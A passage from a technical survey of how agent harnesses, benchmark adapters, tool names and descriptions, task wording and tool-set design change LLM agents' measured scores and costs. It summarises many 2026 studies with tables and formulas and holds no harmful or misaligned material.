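The harness had much less effect in *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), where agents sort scattered records such as meeting notes into folders. *InfoOrgBench* tested nine models in five harnesses. The models' average scores spanned 27.2 points, while the harnesses' average effects ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points. Three reruns of one configuration differed by at most 0.4 points. For seven of the models, the best and worst harnesses were at most 2.3 points apart, and the largest gap for any model was 5.3 points. These tasks mainly require an agent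 to read, search and move files, so a harness may have few opportunities to help or hinder it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues say an experiment on long tasks would refute their thesis if scores varied more across models of comparable ability than across harnesses. The 27.2-point span does not meet that condition, because it runs from weak models to very strong ones. Two closer models in InfoOrgBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, averaged about 71.5 and 69.5. Changing the harness moved each model's score by about 2 points, so the choice between these two models mattered about as much as the choice of harness.

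*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses on programming tasks using open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that the harness changed the cost more than the accuracy.

### Averages that hide pairs

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different quantities. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, separates them by writing the score of model m in harness h on a given run as

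score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is how far the model's average across all harnesses is above or below μ, and βₕ is the same for the harness across all models. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains for a particular pair of model and harness after these terms, and ε is the variation between reruns. The small harness effects in InfoOrgBench are estimates of β alone. The gaps between one model's scores on different harnesses in Harness-Bench contain β, γ and ε, so they can be large even when β is close to zero.

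*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, on 98 tasks from experimental science, such as cleaning raw data and deciding which conclusions it supports.

| Model | Score in Codex | Score in Claude Code | Claude Code minus Codex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.85 | 46.97 | +14.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.82 | 47.42 | +6.60 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.63 | 32.04 | −5.59 |
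| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.59 | 22.12 | −15.47 |

The four differences average 10.4 points in size, but they point in opposite directions and nearly cancel, leaving an average of less than 0.1 points in favor of Codex. The better harness also varied with the type of work. Seed2.1 Pro did better in Codex on biology and on chemistry and materials, but better in Claude Code on physics. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 configurations, likewise found that the best harness for a model usually depends on the benchmark, although a few model-harness pairs stayed ahead on all three benchmarks it used. It had only one run per task and did not match tools and budgets across configurations.

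Training is one likely source of these interactions. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained further on recordings from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Scores for the same models without that training varied far less. A model that has learned to call `read_file` may do badly in a harness where it has to use the command line instead.

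### Uneven connections to the benchmark

To test a harness, researchers need an adapter, the code that passes it the benchmark's tasks and collects its results. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the adapter can affect the score, using the general-purpose harness OpenClaw on 350 programming tasks. The benchmark grades a patch, a file that lists changes to the code. With the same model, OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks using a minimal adapter and 71.2% using a full adapter that collects the changes directly from the code repository. Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4%, from an earlier version of the paper.

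With the minimal adapter, the grader could not apply 69.1% of the patches, compared with less than 1.5% with the full one. Among the patches it could apply, about 62% solved the task with the minimal adapter and 72% with the full one. Most of the 52-point gap therefore comes from patches the grader could not test. A researcher who wrote a careful adapter for one harness and a hasty one for another could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in quality between the harnesses.

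Good adapters do not remove every difference, though. With the full adapter for each of the seven harnesses and the model GLM 5.1, success rates ranged from 62.9% to 73.1%. With the smaller Qwen 3.6-flash, GenericAgent solved 38.5% of tasks and Hermes Agent solved 62.8%. These results average several runs, so rerun noise is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap. GenericAgent also came last with GLM 5.1, where it cost $86 for the whole benchmark while Hermes cost $389. Liu and Han compared three well-developed programming harnesses, which may be more alike than harnesses in general.

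### When the harness supplies what the model lacks

A harness can also make a large difference when it manages something the model is short of, such as input space. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model's input to 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one harness on 169 programming tasks. The first version kept the full conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the input filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The first completely solved 43 tasks (25%) and the second solved 72 (43%). Most current models accept much longer inputs, so this test is deliberately severe. In Liu and Han's experiment, mini-SWE-agent overflowed the input limit of Qwen3.8-27B on 11 of the 45 hard tasks, but the other harnesses also failed most of those tasks.

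A harness can do the difficult part of the task itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues studied a benchmark in which an agent downloads records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the result. The benchmark's standard harness does all of this itself, including retrying failed requests and fetching every page. On one task, seven models in this harness submitted identical, perfectly correct data. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still had perfect scores, GPT-4o fell to 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B fell to zero.

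### Comparing agent frameworks

An agent framework supplies all or part of a harness, so these experiments bear on claims that one framework is better than another. None of the experiments supports a general ranking. In Harness-Bench, six of the seven harnesses each had the highest average score with at least one of the ten models. A team therefore learns little from a comparison that used a model other than its own.

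Matching the harness to the model may bring only a modest gain. Yao and colleagues used some of their tasks to pick the best harness for each model, then tested those choices on the rest. This raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points compared with using one harness for all models, and left the average score almost unchanged.

The choice of harness also depends on what counts as success. With GLM-5.3, OpenCode and Codex were less than 2 points apart in average score, but OpenCode completed 35.8% of the tasks in full and Codex 22.3%. That difference matters to a business that needs every part to be correct, though one that can use partly finished work might reasonably treat the two as equal. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that the preferred harness for a model can change with the measure.

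Small advertised gains deserve particular caution. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, advertises a 2.4-point gain for its own harness over Claude Code on the same model. The gain may be real, but a single run of 445 tasks would usually be too small to confirm it. To support a claim of this size, the developer would need to run both harnesses repeatedly, with adapters of equal quality and the same limits on time, output and internet access.

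Token use and cost often differ much more between harnesses than pass rates do, and those differences are easier to establish. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found pass-rate differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses with the same model, and only the largest was clearly distinguishable from zero. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In Liu and Han's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved hard task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in passes from the more expensive harness. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

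One reason for such differences is the fixed text that a harness sends with every step. It is about 16,600 tokens long in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Despite its short fixed text, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and its history grew with each step.

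## What happens when the wording of tools or tasks changes?

Two harnesses differ in their tools, instructions and limits, so comparing them rarely shows which difference changed the score. A perturbation, a deliberate change to one part of a test that leaves the goal achievable, can isolate a single cause. Many perturbations change only text, such as a tool's name, its description or the user's request.

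### Altered tasks and their clean twins

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, built a test of this kind from two existing benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks across everyday software, which an agent either passes or fails. Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from each and made 12 altered versions of every task, by crossing four targets with three kinds of change. Their examples for a programming task show the scheme:

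| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Omits how long a cache should keep data | Adds an earlier request about something else | Names the wrong branch |
| Procedures | Omits a required approval | Keeps an obsolete workflow beside the current one | Puts merging before testing |
| Carried-over context | Drops an error report needed for the diagnosis | Adds talk about another repository | Links a setting to the wrong module |
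| Tool contract | Hides a required argument | Adds duplicate names for one operation | Advertises `search-code` when the server has `search_code` |

A language model writes each edit, guided by worked examples. A separate model then checks that only one target changed, the goal is the same, at least one route to the right result remains, and the task still runs. A version that fails any check is rewritten. Each agent then attempts the clean task and its altered versions in the same harness, Codex, with the same grader. If C is the clean score and P is the average score on the altered versions, the relative loss is 100 × (C − P)/C.

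All ten models' scores fell on both benchmarks. The average dropped from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. Clean scores were a poor guide to which models would lose most. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score on APEX-Agents, 88.0, but fell to 47.0 and seventh place, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3.

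A model's robustness on one benchmark also did little to predict its robustness on the other. If you rank the ten models by relative loss on each benchmark, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Kimi-K3 lost the least on APEX-Agents but came sixth on Toolathlon. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, though, and each model attempted each version only once. Losses on Toolathlon are especially uncertain because the scores were low. GLM-5.2 passed 4 of the 25 clean tasks; if it had passed 3, its loss would have been about 41% instead of 55.6%.

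The most harmful changes also differed between the benchmarks, at least for the five models with complete results. On APEX-Agents, edits to the procedures did the most damage, and redundant material hurt more than missing or incorrect material. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other combination of edit type and location.

### Whether the altered tasks are fair

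Xu and colleagues changed the test for missing information so that an agent would not lose marks for lacking a fact that nobody gave it. The agent can ask for the omitted fact, and a simulated user then supplies it.

One of their examples shows that an agent can fail even when the missing fact is easy to find. The task is to calculate how much value an acquisition adds, and the right answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The buyer trades at 17.1 times earnings and pays 4.5 times earnings for a company that earns 466 million dollars. The edit removed the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the number still appeared twice in a presentation that the agent could open. The agent didn't ask for the number or look for it, and instead multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.

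A language model judged whether the altered tasks were solvable, so these safeguards may have let some impossible ones through. The wrong-branch example in the table also looks unfair, because an agent that works on the branch the user named has arguably done its job. The instructions for writing the actual edits were stricter. They allowed typos and odd spellings but no changes to numbers, dates or the things a request refers to.

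Tasks with missing information also differ from the rest because they test whether an agent notices the gap and asks about it. This makes the Toolathlon average harder to interpret, since missing information caused so much of the drop in scores there. It is much less of a problem for APEX-Agents, because redundant edits leave every necessary fact in place.

### False descriptions raise no error

Xu and colleagues also looked more closely at 67 edits to tool contracts, using only the model Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered the success rate by 21.1 points. Adding a fake tool lowered it by 4.3 points, and removing a real one lowered it by 5.3.

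Their explanation is that a false description gives the agent no sign of trouble. If an agent calls a tool that does not exist, it usually gets an error and can try something else. But according to one false description, `read_text_file` could open only certain types of file. An agent that believed this would not try the tool on other files, so nothing would correct it.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four successes in 19 edits, compared with one in 19 for removed tools and one in 23 for fake ones. The groups also contained different tasks.

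An audit of another model is consistent with this explanation. Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had passed the clean task and failed an altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never flagged a value or conclusion as possibly wrong, and it did not flag its instructions, context or tools as possibly faulty in any of the 30. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. Some of the 30 failures may be due to chance, because the clean tasks were not rerun to measure how often the agent fails them anyway.

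Success rates also don't measure the extra work an altered task can take. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on an altered task, it used 73% more tokens on average than on a clean one. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for most of the increase.

### Understanding or memorized names

A model that uses a tool correctly may have understood the tool's description or memorized its name during training. Developers often fine-tune models on trajectories, which are recordings of a stronger model's runs. If the benchmark uses the same tool names as those recordings, we can't tell from the score whether the model understood the descriptions or remembered the names.

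*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing only the names of the actions. It replaces each name with a synonym, such as `press` for `click`, or with a meaningless symbol. The agent still gets a full description of every action, and the actions themselves and the environment stay the same. An agent that relies on the descriptions should do about as well as it did with the old names.

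Some fine-tuned agents scored far lower when the wording changed. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the mid-sized AgentLM model's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when synonyms replaced the original wording, and to 3.1 when symbols did. In one recorded failure, a fine-tuned agent kept writing `click` after the environment had listed only `find` and `press` as valid.

In other environments, fine-tuning had taught the models something that outlasted the names. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma3-12B on recordings that included SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks:

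| Gemma3-12B in SciWorld | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.7 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| Gain | 46.0 | 21.4 | 20.8 |

A little under half of the gain survived the renaming. The rest depended on the old names.

Models without this fine-tuning mostly scored about the same with the new names, which suggests that the renaming did not make the tasks much harder. There were exceptions, such as GPT-5-mini, which scored 36.2 in WebShop with the original names and 1.25 with symbols.

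The choice of replacement names also matters. *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of how agents discover what tools do, tried pronounceable nonsense words such as "mifkand" with a Claude Opus model. The words read like names from a fantasy game, and the model invented game rules and hints to match.

Gu and colleagues also measured preference by offering agents the old name and a synonym for the same action. If an agent uses the old name nₒ times and the synonym nₛ times on a task, its preference is (nₒ + 1)/(nₛ + 1). Interface Reliance is the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks, and a value of 1 means no preference. The mid-sized AgentLM model scored 15.5 in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. It scored 1.00 in WebShop, even though renaming had reduced its success there to almost nothing. An agent with no preference between two names can evidently still fail when only the new one is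 available, so the preference measure can't replace the renaming test.

Recent strong models are sensitive to names too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct tool for each request with an equivalent one under a different name, and checked by hand that a valid solution remained. Four recent models chose a wrong or nonexistent tool for 3.9% to 8.6% of requests with the original tools, and for 19.6% to 31.4% with the replacements. A wrong choice does not necessarily make the task fail, because an agent that gets an error message may recover on its next call.

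To find the cause, Qi and colleagues hid the tool list from six models and asked each one, ten times per request, to produce a tool call anyway. The models often invented the same tool name repeatedly. The more consistently a model invented a name, the more likely it was to choose wrongly when the available tool had a different name.

They then tested five published methods for reducing such errors on two smaller models. The methods reduced errors by an average of 8 points on the tool definitions they had been tuned for. But across all six versions of the definitions, no method had a lower average error rate than the unmodified model. A benchmark that used only the definitions the methods were tuned for would have shown all five as improvements.

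### Training in one harness

Models can become attached to a whole harness as well as to names. The 29-point loss between harnesses that Liu and Han cite comes from Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, who tested four fine-tuned models and the models they were based on. These are the two that learned from recordings made in the harness OpenHands, with the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

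| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuned by Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuned as SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |

The 29-point loss is the Nebius model's drop from 49.7 to 20.4. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode because OpenCode could not parse the format of its tool calls. That is a compatibility fault, so the loss is weak evidence of how well the model can program.

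Fine-tuning probably does not explain all of these gaps. Qwen3-32B's score varied by 21 points across the harnesses without any further training. Differences in test conditions may also contribute, because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores are published results, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other harnesses themselves. The Nebius model still beat its base model in every harness, but its training helped much less in mini-SWE-agent than in the harness it was trained in.

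These results can't show how much of the loss comes from the tools. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed only the tools. They trained agents on 13 household tools, then tested them with every tool and parameter renamed, and again with the renamed tools merged into five. Agents trained with one-line descriptions did well on the original tools, but their success fell drastically on the merged ones. Agents adapted much better if their training harness had also listed the valid tools at each step.

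Developers have begun to train models on several harnesses at once. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding 1.3 billion tokens of recordings from harnesses such as OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. This reduces the drop in performance on unfamiliar harnesses but does not eliminate it. *Orchard* (2026) reports that Scale-SWE, a model that solves 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified in its own harness, produced no valid output in any other. Orchard's own model, trained on two harnesses, transferred better, but its score still fell substantially in a harness it was not trained on.

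The training method may matter as much as the variety of the training. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model fine-tuned on recordings made valid submissions in 17.7% of attempts in an unfamiliar harness, while a model of the same size trained with the paper's own method did so in 83.9%.

### Repairing calls after interface drift

Deployed tools change after an agent starts using them. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) imitated this with three changes that left the underlying tools alone: adding outdated examples or marketing language to descriptions, renaming or reordering parameters, and offering an extra tool with a similar description. On 300 requests from dialogues, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by 1.3 points with the changed descriptions, 0.7 with the changed parameters,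 4.7 with the extra tool, and 5.0 with all three changes together.

Qi and colleagues changed the tools' names, so the small effect of rewording does not contradict their results. Each of the 300 requests also came with only one tool unless the experiment added another, so the model had little chance to choose the wrong tool.

The proposed remedy, SchemaShield-Lite, needs no training. A program checks each call against the tool's current schema. If the call names no tool, the model chooses again from the visible tools. The model then receives its faulty call with a list of the errors and can correct it once.

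| Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy (%) | Dialogue requests | BFCL requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| After drift | 71.7 | 58.0 |
| After drift, with repair | 81.3 | 80.5 |

Asking the model again without the error list raised accuracy by only about 1 to 2 points in separate runs, so most of the gain comes from the list. But the gains overstate how much of the accuracy lost to drift the method recovers, because it also corrects mistakes that the model made before the tools changed. These account for 10 of the 29 improved answers on the dialogues and 12 of 45 on BFCL. The benefit also varied a lot between models. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool's name even after a second attempt, and repair raised its score only from 63.5% to 66.5%. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points to drift, so there was little to repair.

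A schema check can catch only calls that break the schema. In this experiment, nearly all the failures caused by drift involved such calls (65 of 67 with Qwen3.5-9B). The check would miss a well-formed call that does the wrong thing. This can happen when an agent relies on a false description, or when GitHub's server changes whether new repositories are private by default.

### Rewording the task

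Users phrase the same request in different ways, but most benchmarks use one wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task in tau-bench and in GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants. The 15 models they tested differed substantially in how sensitive they were to paraphrasing. The models differed less in how they handled failing tools and changed parameter names and data formats, which most of them handled well.

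Their robustness score probably exaggerates models' sensitivity to wording somewhat. It divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording and counts any result above 1 as 1. Chance can therefore lower the score but never push it above 1. With only 26 tasks from tau-bench, a model whose accuracy doesn't depend on wording could easily appear slightly sensitive to it.

Rewording can also change how models rank against each other. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested six open-weight models on ordinary benchmarks without tools and found that a single change to the prompt altered their ranking in 63% of cases. Some of the most disruptive changes only added quotation marks and blank lines.

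Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, found that model rankings depended more on wording when the models used tools, even though a program returns the same answer however the user phrases the question. They tested six open models with five wordings and counted a reversal when each model in a pair led the other by more than 5 points under at least one wording. With tools, 4 of the 15 pairs reversed on questions about molecules and 4 on questions about music, while none reversed when the models reasoned without tools.

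The wording affects whether the model calls the tool at all. If c is the share of questions on which it makes a call, a₁ its accuracy on those questions and a₀ its accuracy on the others, then

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it calls the tool and 50% when it does not. A wording that lowers its call rate from 95% to 55% cuts its accuracy from about 96% to 76%, although its knowledge of chemistry has not changed. Actual call rates can vary even more. On some tasks, Qwen2.5-72B called a tool on at most 3% of questions when the prompt asked for the answer alone, and on at least 61% under every other wording.

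Two further experiments support this explanation. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the tool's answer directly in the prompt, so the model had no call to make, the wording made almost no difference. They also had three of the models call the tool in their built-in format instead of in plain text. These models then called the tool on every molecule question under all five wordings, and their comparisons became stable.

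The built-in format helped less where the tools return only an intermediate result. Mistral-Small-24B still called a tool on 28% to 90% of questions about financial tables, depending on the wording.

Choosing a model by testing only one wording led to a modest loss of accuracy on average. Using the best model under one wording for the other four lost 3 points on the music questions and less than 1 point elsewhere.

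## Does it matter how many tools there are and how work is divided among them?

Adding, splitting or merging tools changes the choices an agent has, whereas renaming a tool does not. Recent models handle large tool sets much better than models from 2024 did, provided the tool definitions fit into the input. How work is divided among the tools can matter more than how many there are. In one experiment on diagnosing software failures, the same model's accuracy on the same data ranged from 53% to 85%, depending on which tools it had.

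### How extra tools can hurt

A harness normally sends every tool definition with every step, so a large tool set takes up input space throughout a run. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the definitions of 120 tools for managing cloud networks take over 166,000 tokens with models such as Qwen3-MAX, and choosing a tool and writing the call took more than 100 seconds. As the tool set grew, the share of requests on which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

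The number of tools is only a rough guide to how many tokens they use. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026), 200 tools used about 47,000 tokens per step, or 235 per tool, while the cloud tools averaged nearly 1,400 tokens each.

Extra tools can also make it harder for an agent to pick the right one. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on shortlists from a retrieval system. The model picked the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% when the system adapted the length of the list and usually showed fewer. The gap was wider on requests where the right tool was on the list but not at the top (60.9% with five tools, 76.8% with the adaptive list). However, a short list may leave out the tool the agent needs.

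A third problem is that tools acting on the same system can conflict. The agent in *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) has 21 tools for one business program: 13 operate its on-screen forms, 6 read and write its records directly, and 2 find and run custom actions. Such an agent could correct a supplier's address in the records while an open form still showed the old one, then save the form and overwrite the correction. Microsoft's example of two agents working on different branches of a repository has the same cause. Because the problem comes from overlap, it can occur with only three tools and might never occur with 300 unrelated ones.

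### Success with larger tool sets

OpenAI used to recommend giving a model fewer than 20 functions at a time. Many current models can handle far more. *ComplexMCP* (2026) added irrelevant tools to the ones a task needed and found that the performance of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 dropped markedly above 300 tools, while Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found a slight downward trend for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-235B.

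The model's input limit restricts the number of tools much more strictly. Rai gave Qwen3.8-27B ten tasks with all the tool definitions in the prompt. It solved nine with 42 tools and eight with 200, a difference that could easily be chance. It solved none with 2,000 because the definitions no longer fit.

Some apparent effects of tool count may have other causes. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's score falls from 78.2 in scenarios with one tool to 62.3 in those with seven. But scenarios with more tools are also more complex, and that complexity may explain the drop. The score is more strongly associated with the number of turns, falling from 82.3 at one turn to 51.2 at seven.

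A larger tool set can even help. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 on 454 office tasks, first with only the tools the benchmark's designers had marked as necessary for each task and then with a much larger catalog. The pass rate rose from 26.0% to 30.2%, but token use almost tripled. The agents may have found uses for tools the designers had not marked.

### Losing tasks as the harness grows

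That comparison shows the average effect of a large catalog. EvoHarnessBench mainly tests whether an agent can still complete tasks it completed earlier as its harness grows. Ke and colleagues took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks and arranged them in 17 streams. Each stream has three to six stages and adds one kind of capability, either tools, skills (written procedures that the agent can look up) or specialist helper agents. The most widely needed capabilities come first, and none are removed. The agent first attempts a task at the earliest stage that has everything the task requires, then attempts it again at later stages with no memory of earlier attempts.

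The measure of retention is backward transfer. For the group of tasks that enters at stage i, let nᵢ be the number of tasks, aᵢ the pass rate on entry and bᵢ the pass rate at the final stage. Then, over all groups except the last,

backward transfer = Σ nᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

A negative value means the agent passes fewer of the earlier tasks after the harness grows. The paper's appendix defines the value as a simple difference, but its main text describes the reported values as relative changes. As a relative change, a fall from 6% to 4% would be −33%.

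The worst results were −5.3% for tools, −4.0% for skills and −34.7% for helper agents. The last figure comes from Codex running GPT-5 on tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work. The lead agent had no tools of its own and had to delegate everything to a pool that grew from 2 specialists to 24. The −34.7% must be a relative change, because the agent passed only about 5% of these tasks even with just the specialists it needed. With the full pool it passed 4.2% of 63 tasks, or fewer than three, so losing about one task per run could produce that drop.

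The paper's opening diagram shows larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, but its summary table and the project page, Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, both give the worst case as −34.7%. There is reasonable evidence that growth can make an agent fail some tasks it used to complete, but the size of the worst case is very uncertain.

In the office tasks, agents that failed a task they had previously completed had more often stopped calling a helper that contributed to the earlier success than been distracted by new helpers. Some of this would probably also happen if the test were rerun unchanged, since an agent does not delegate the same way every time.

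### The same capabilities behind different tools

Researchers can study how work is divided among tools, separately from how many capabilities the agent has, by offering the same functions through different tools. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) did this for programming agents. In the baseline version, the agent had only a command line. Four other versions added a scratchpad, a tool for recording hypotheses, a search tool that takes plain-language questions, or simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files. In a sixth version, the agent wrote Python code instead of calling tools. None of these versions gave the agent information or actions that it could not get from the command line. Three models attempted 65 programming issues ten times in each version, for a total of 11,700 runs.

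The share of attempts that succeeded was similar across the six versions, but other results differed:

- The simple file tools raised consistency for all three models. For Qwen3Coder-30B, pass^9 rose from 0.020 to 0.094, probably because the model made fewer malformed commands and broken edits. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 0.266 to 0.280, which is about one issue in 65.
- Plain-language search led agents to over 11% more of the relevant files, but their final solutions hardly became more varied.
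- Python needed up to 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens, because the agent could combine several operations in one block of code.
- The hypothesis tool and the scratchpad changed little.

A benchmark that reported only average success would have missed all of these differences.

Merging tools has a more visible effect on small models. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with up to 20.9 billion parameters on operating simulated devices such as home sensors and warehouse robots. It kept the user's request, the data and the underlying functions the same, but grouped the functions in four ways: eight to ten narrow tools, four task-level tools, one tool for reading and one for writing, or a single tool for everything. Each model attempted 81 scenarios three times with each grouping.

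| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8–10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models did best with four tools. With a single tool, the model has to specify the whole operation in the arguments, and in over a quarter of runs it made no tool call.

But four may not be the ideal number, because the levels also differ in how much each call does. One home-security request needs eight calls with the narrow tools, three with the four task-level tools, and five with either one or two tools. The four-tool version may do better partly because it needs fewer correct calls in a row. The experiment also does not show whether the pattern holds for much larger models.

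### When a tool does the analysis

A designer also has to decide how much reasoning to put inside the tools. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, studied this in root-cause analysis, where an agent has to identify which part of a system caused a failure and what kind of failure it was. They built 24 tools at three levels. Data tools fetch measurements, analysis tools detect anomalies and relationships, and diagnosis tools return a ranked list of suspects. In a separate version, the agent had only Python. The 375 cases, the underlying measurements and the main task instructions stayed the same.

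| Tools given to Qwen3.7-Plus | Correct source | Correct failure type | Tokens per case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Python only | 85.4% | 41.4% | 50,400 |
| Data | 52.7% | 24.3% | 53,700 |
| Analysis | 68.8% | 44.4% | 142,900 |
| Diagnosis | 82.8% | 45.6% | 22,800 |
| Analysis and diagnosis | 78.2% | 48.6% | 79,000 |
| All three levels | 78.0% | 49.0% | 95,100 |

Adding the analysis tools to the diagnosis tools lowered the agent's accuracy at finding the source by 4.6 points, although the diagnosis tools still returned practically the same suspects. The agent was more likely to reject a correct suspect after seeing other evidence. With diagnosis tools alone, it rejected a correct top suspect in 4.2% of runs and corrected a wrong one in 2.7%, a net loss of 1.5 points. With the analysis tools added, the figures were 9.3% and 3.8%, a net loss of 5.5 points. This 4-point increase in net loss accounts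 for most of the drop in accuracy.

The best tool set also depends on the model. Qwen3-8B found the source in 14.8% of cases with Python alone and 59.6% with data and analysis tools, while the same change lowered the much stronger Qwen3.7-Plus from 85.4% to 64.0%. Giving Qwen3-8B the diagnosis tools as well cut its accuracy to 45.7%, even though it used them in only 0.8% of runs. Having them available seems to have disrupted its work, since its runs became longer and contained more invalid calls.

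Even for one model, averaging across systems can hide opposite effects. Adding analysis tools to diagnosis tools raised Qwen3.7-Plus's accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0% on one of the three systems tested, but lowered it from 90.1% to 80.5% on another of similar size. If only the first system had been tested, the larger tool set would have looked better.

### Schemas against prose

Designers can also change the format of a tool's definition without changing the tool. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) generated a prose description and a schema from the same specification, so both contained the same information. A third version used the schema and also returned detailed messages about invalid calls. All three versions used the same tools, eight software-diagnosis tasks and step limits.

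The schema reduced invalid calls from an average of 5.39 per run to 3.72, but valid calls that made no progress rose from 0.93 to 3.03, so the combined total rose slightly, from 6.32 to 6.75. The detailed error messages changed neither average.

The only model tested had half a billion parameters and solved none of the tasks in any version, so the experiment can't show whether schemas help agents succeed. But it does show why counting invalid calls is a poor substitute for measuring success.

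### Finding tools on demand

Harnesses increasingly let the model search for tools and load a definition only when it needs one, instead of showing every tool at once. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, recommends this when there are more than about 15 tools. Claude Code's version shortens the initial prompt by about 40%. Codex's search ranks tools by matching words. Hermes replaces a long list with three general search-and-call tools once the definitions would fill more than 10% of the model's input limit. Because input limits differ between models, the same harness could show one model all of an MCP server's tools and require another to search for them.

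Search solves the space problem but introduces retrieval errors. With Rai's retrieval method, the candidate list contained every tool the task needed in 65% of cases with 200 tools and in 44% with 2,000. *ToolSearcher* (2026) found that all the methods it compared became less accurate as the library grew from 4,000 tools to 16,000.

A high retrieval rate can also be misleading if the list is long. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) considers an agent with 58 tools, about four of which suit a given task. A random list of 20 would include at least one of the four with probability

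1 − (38 × 37 × 36 × 35)/(58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 83%

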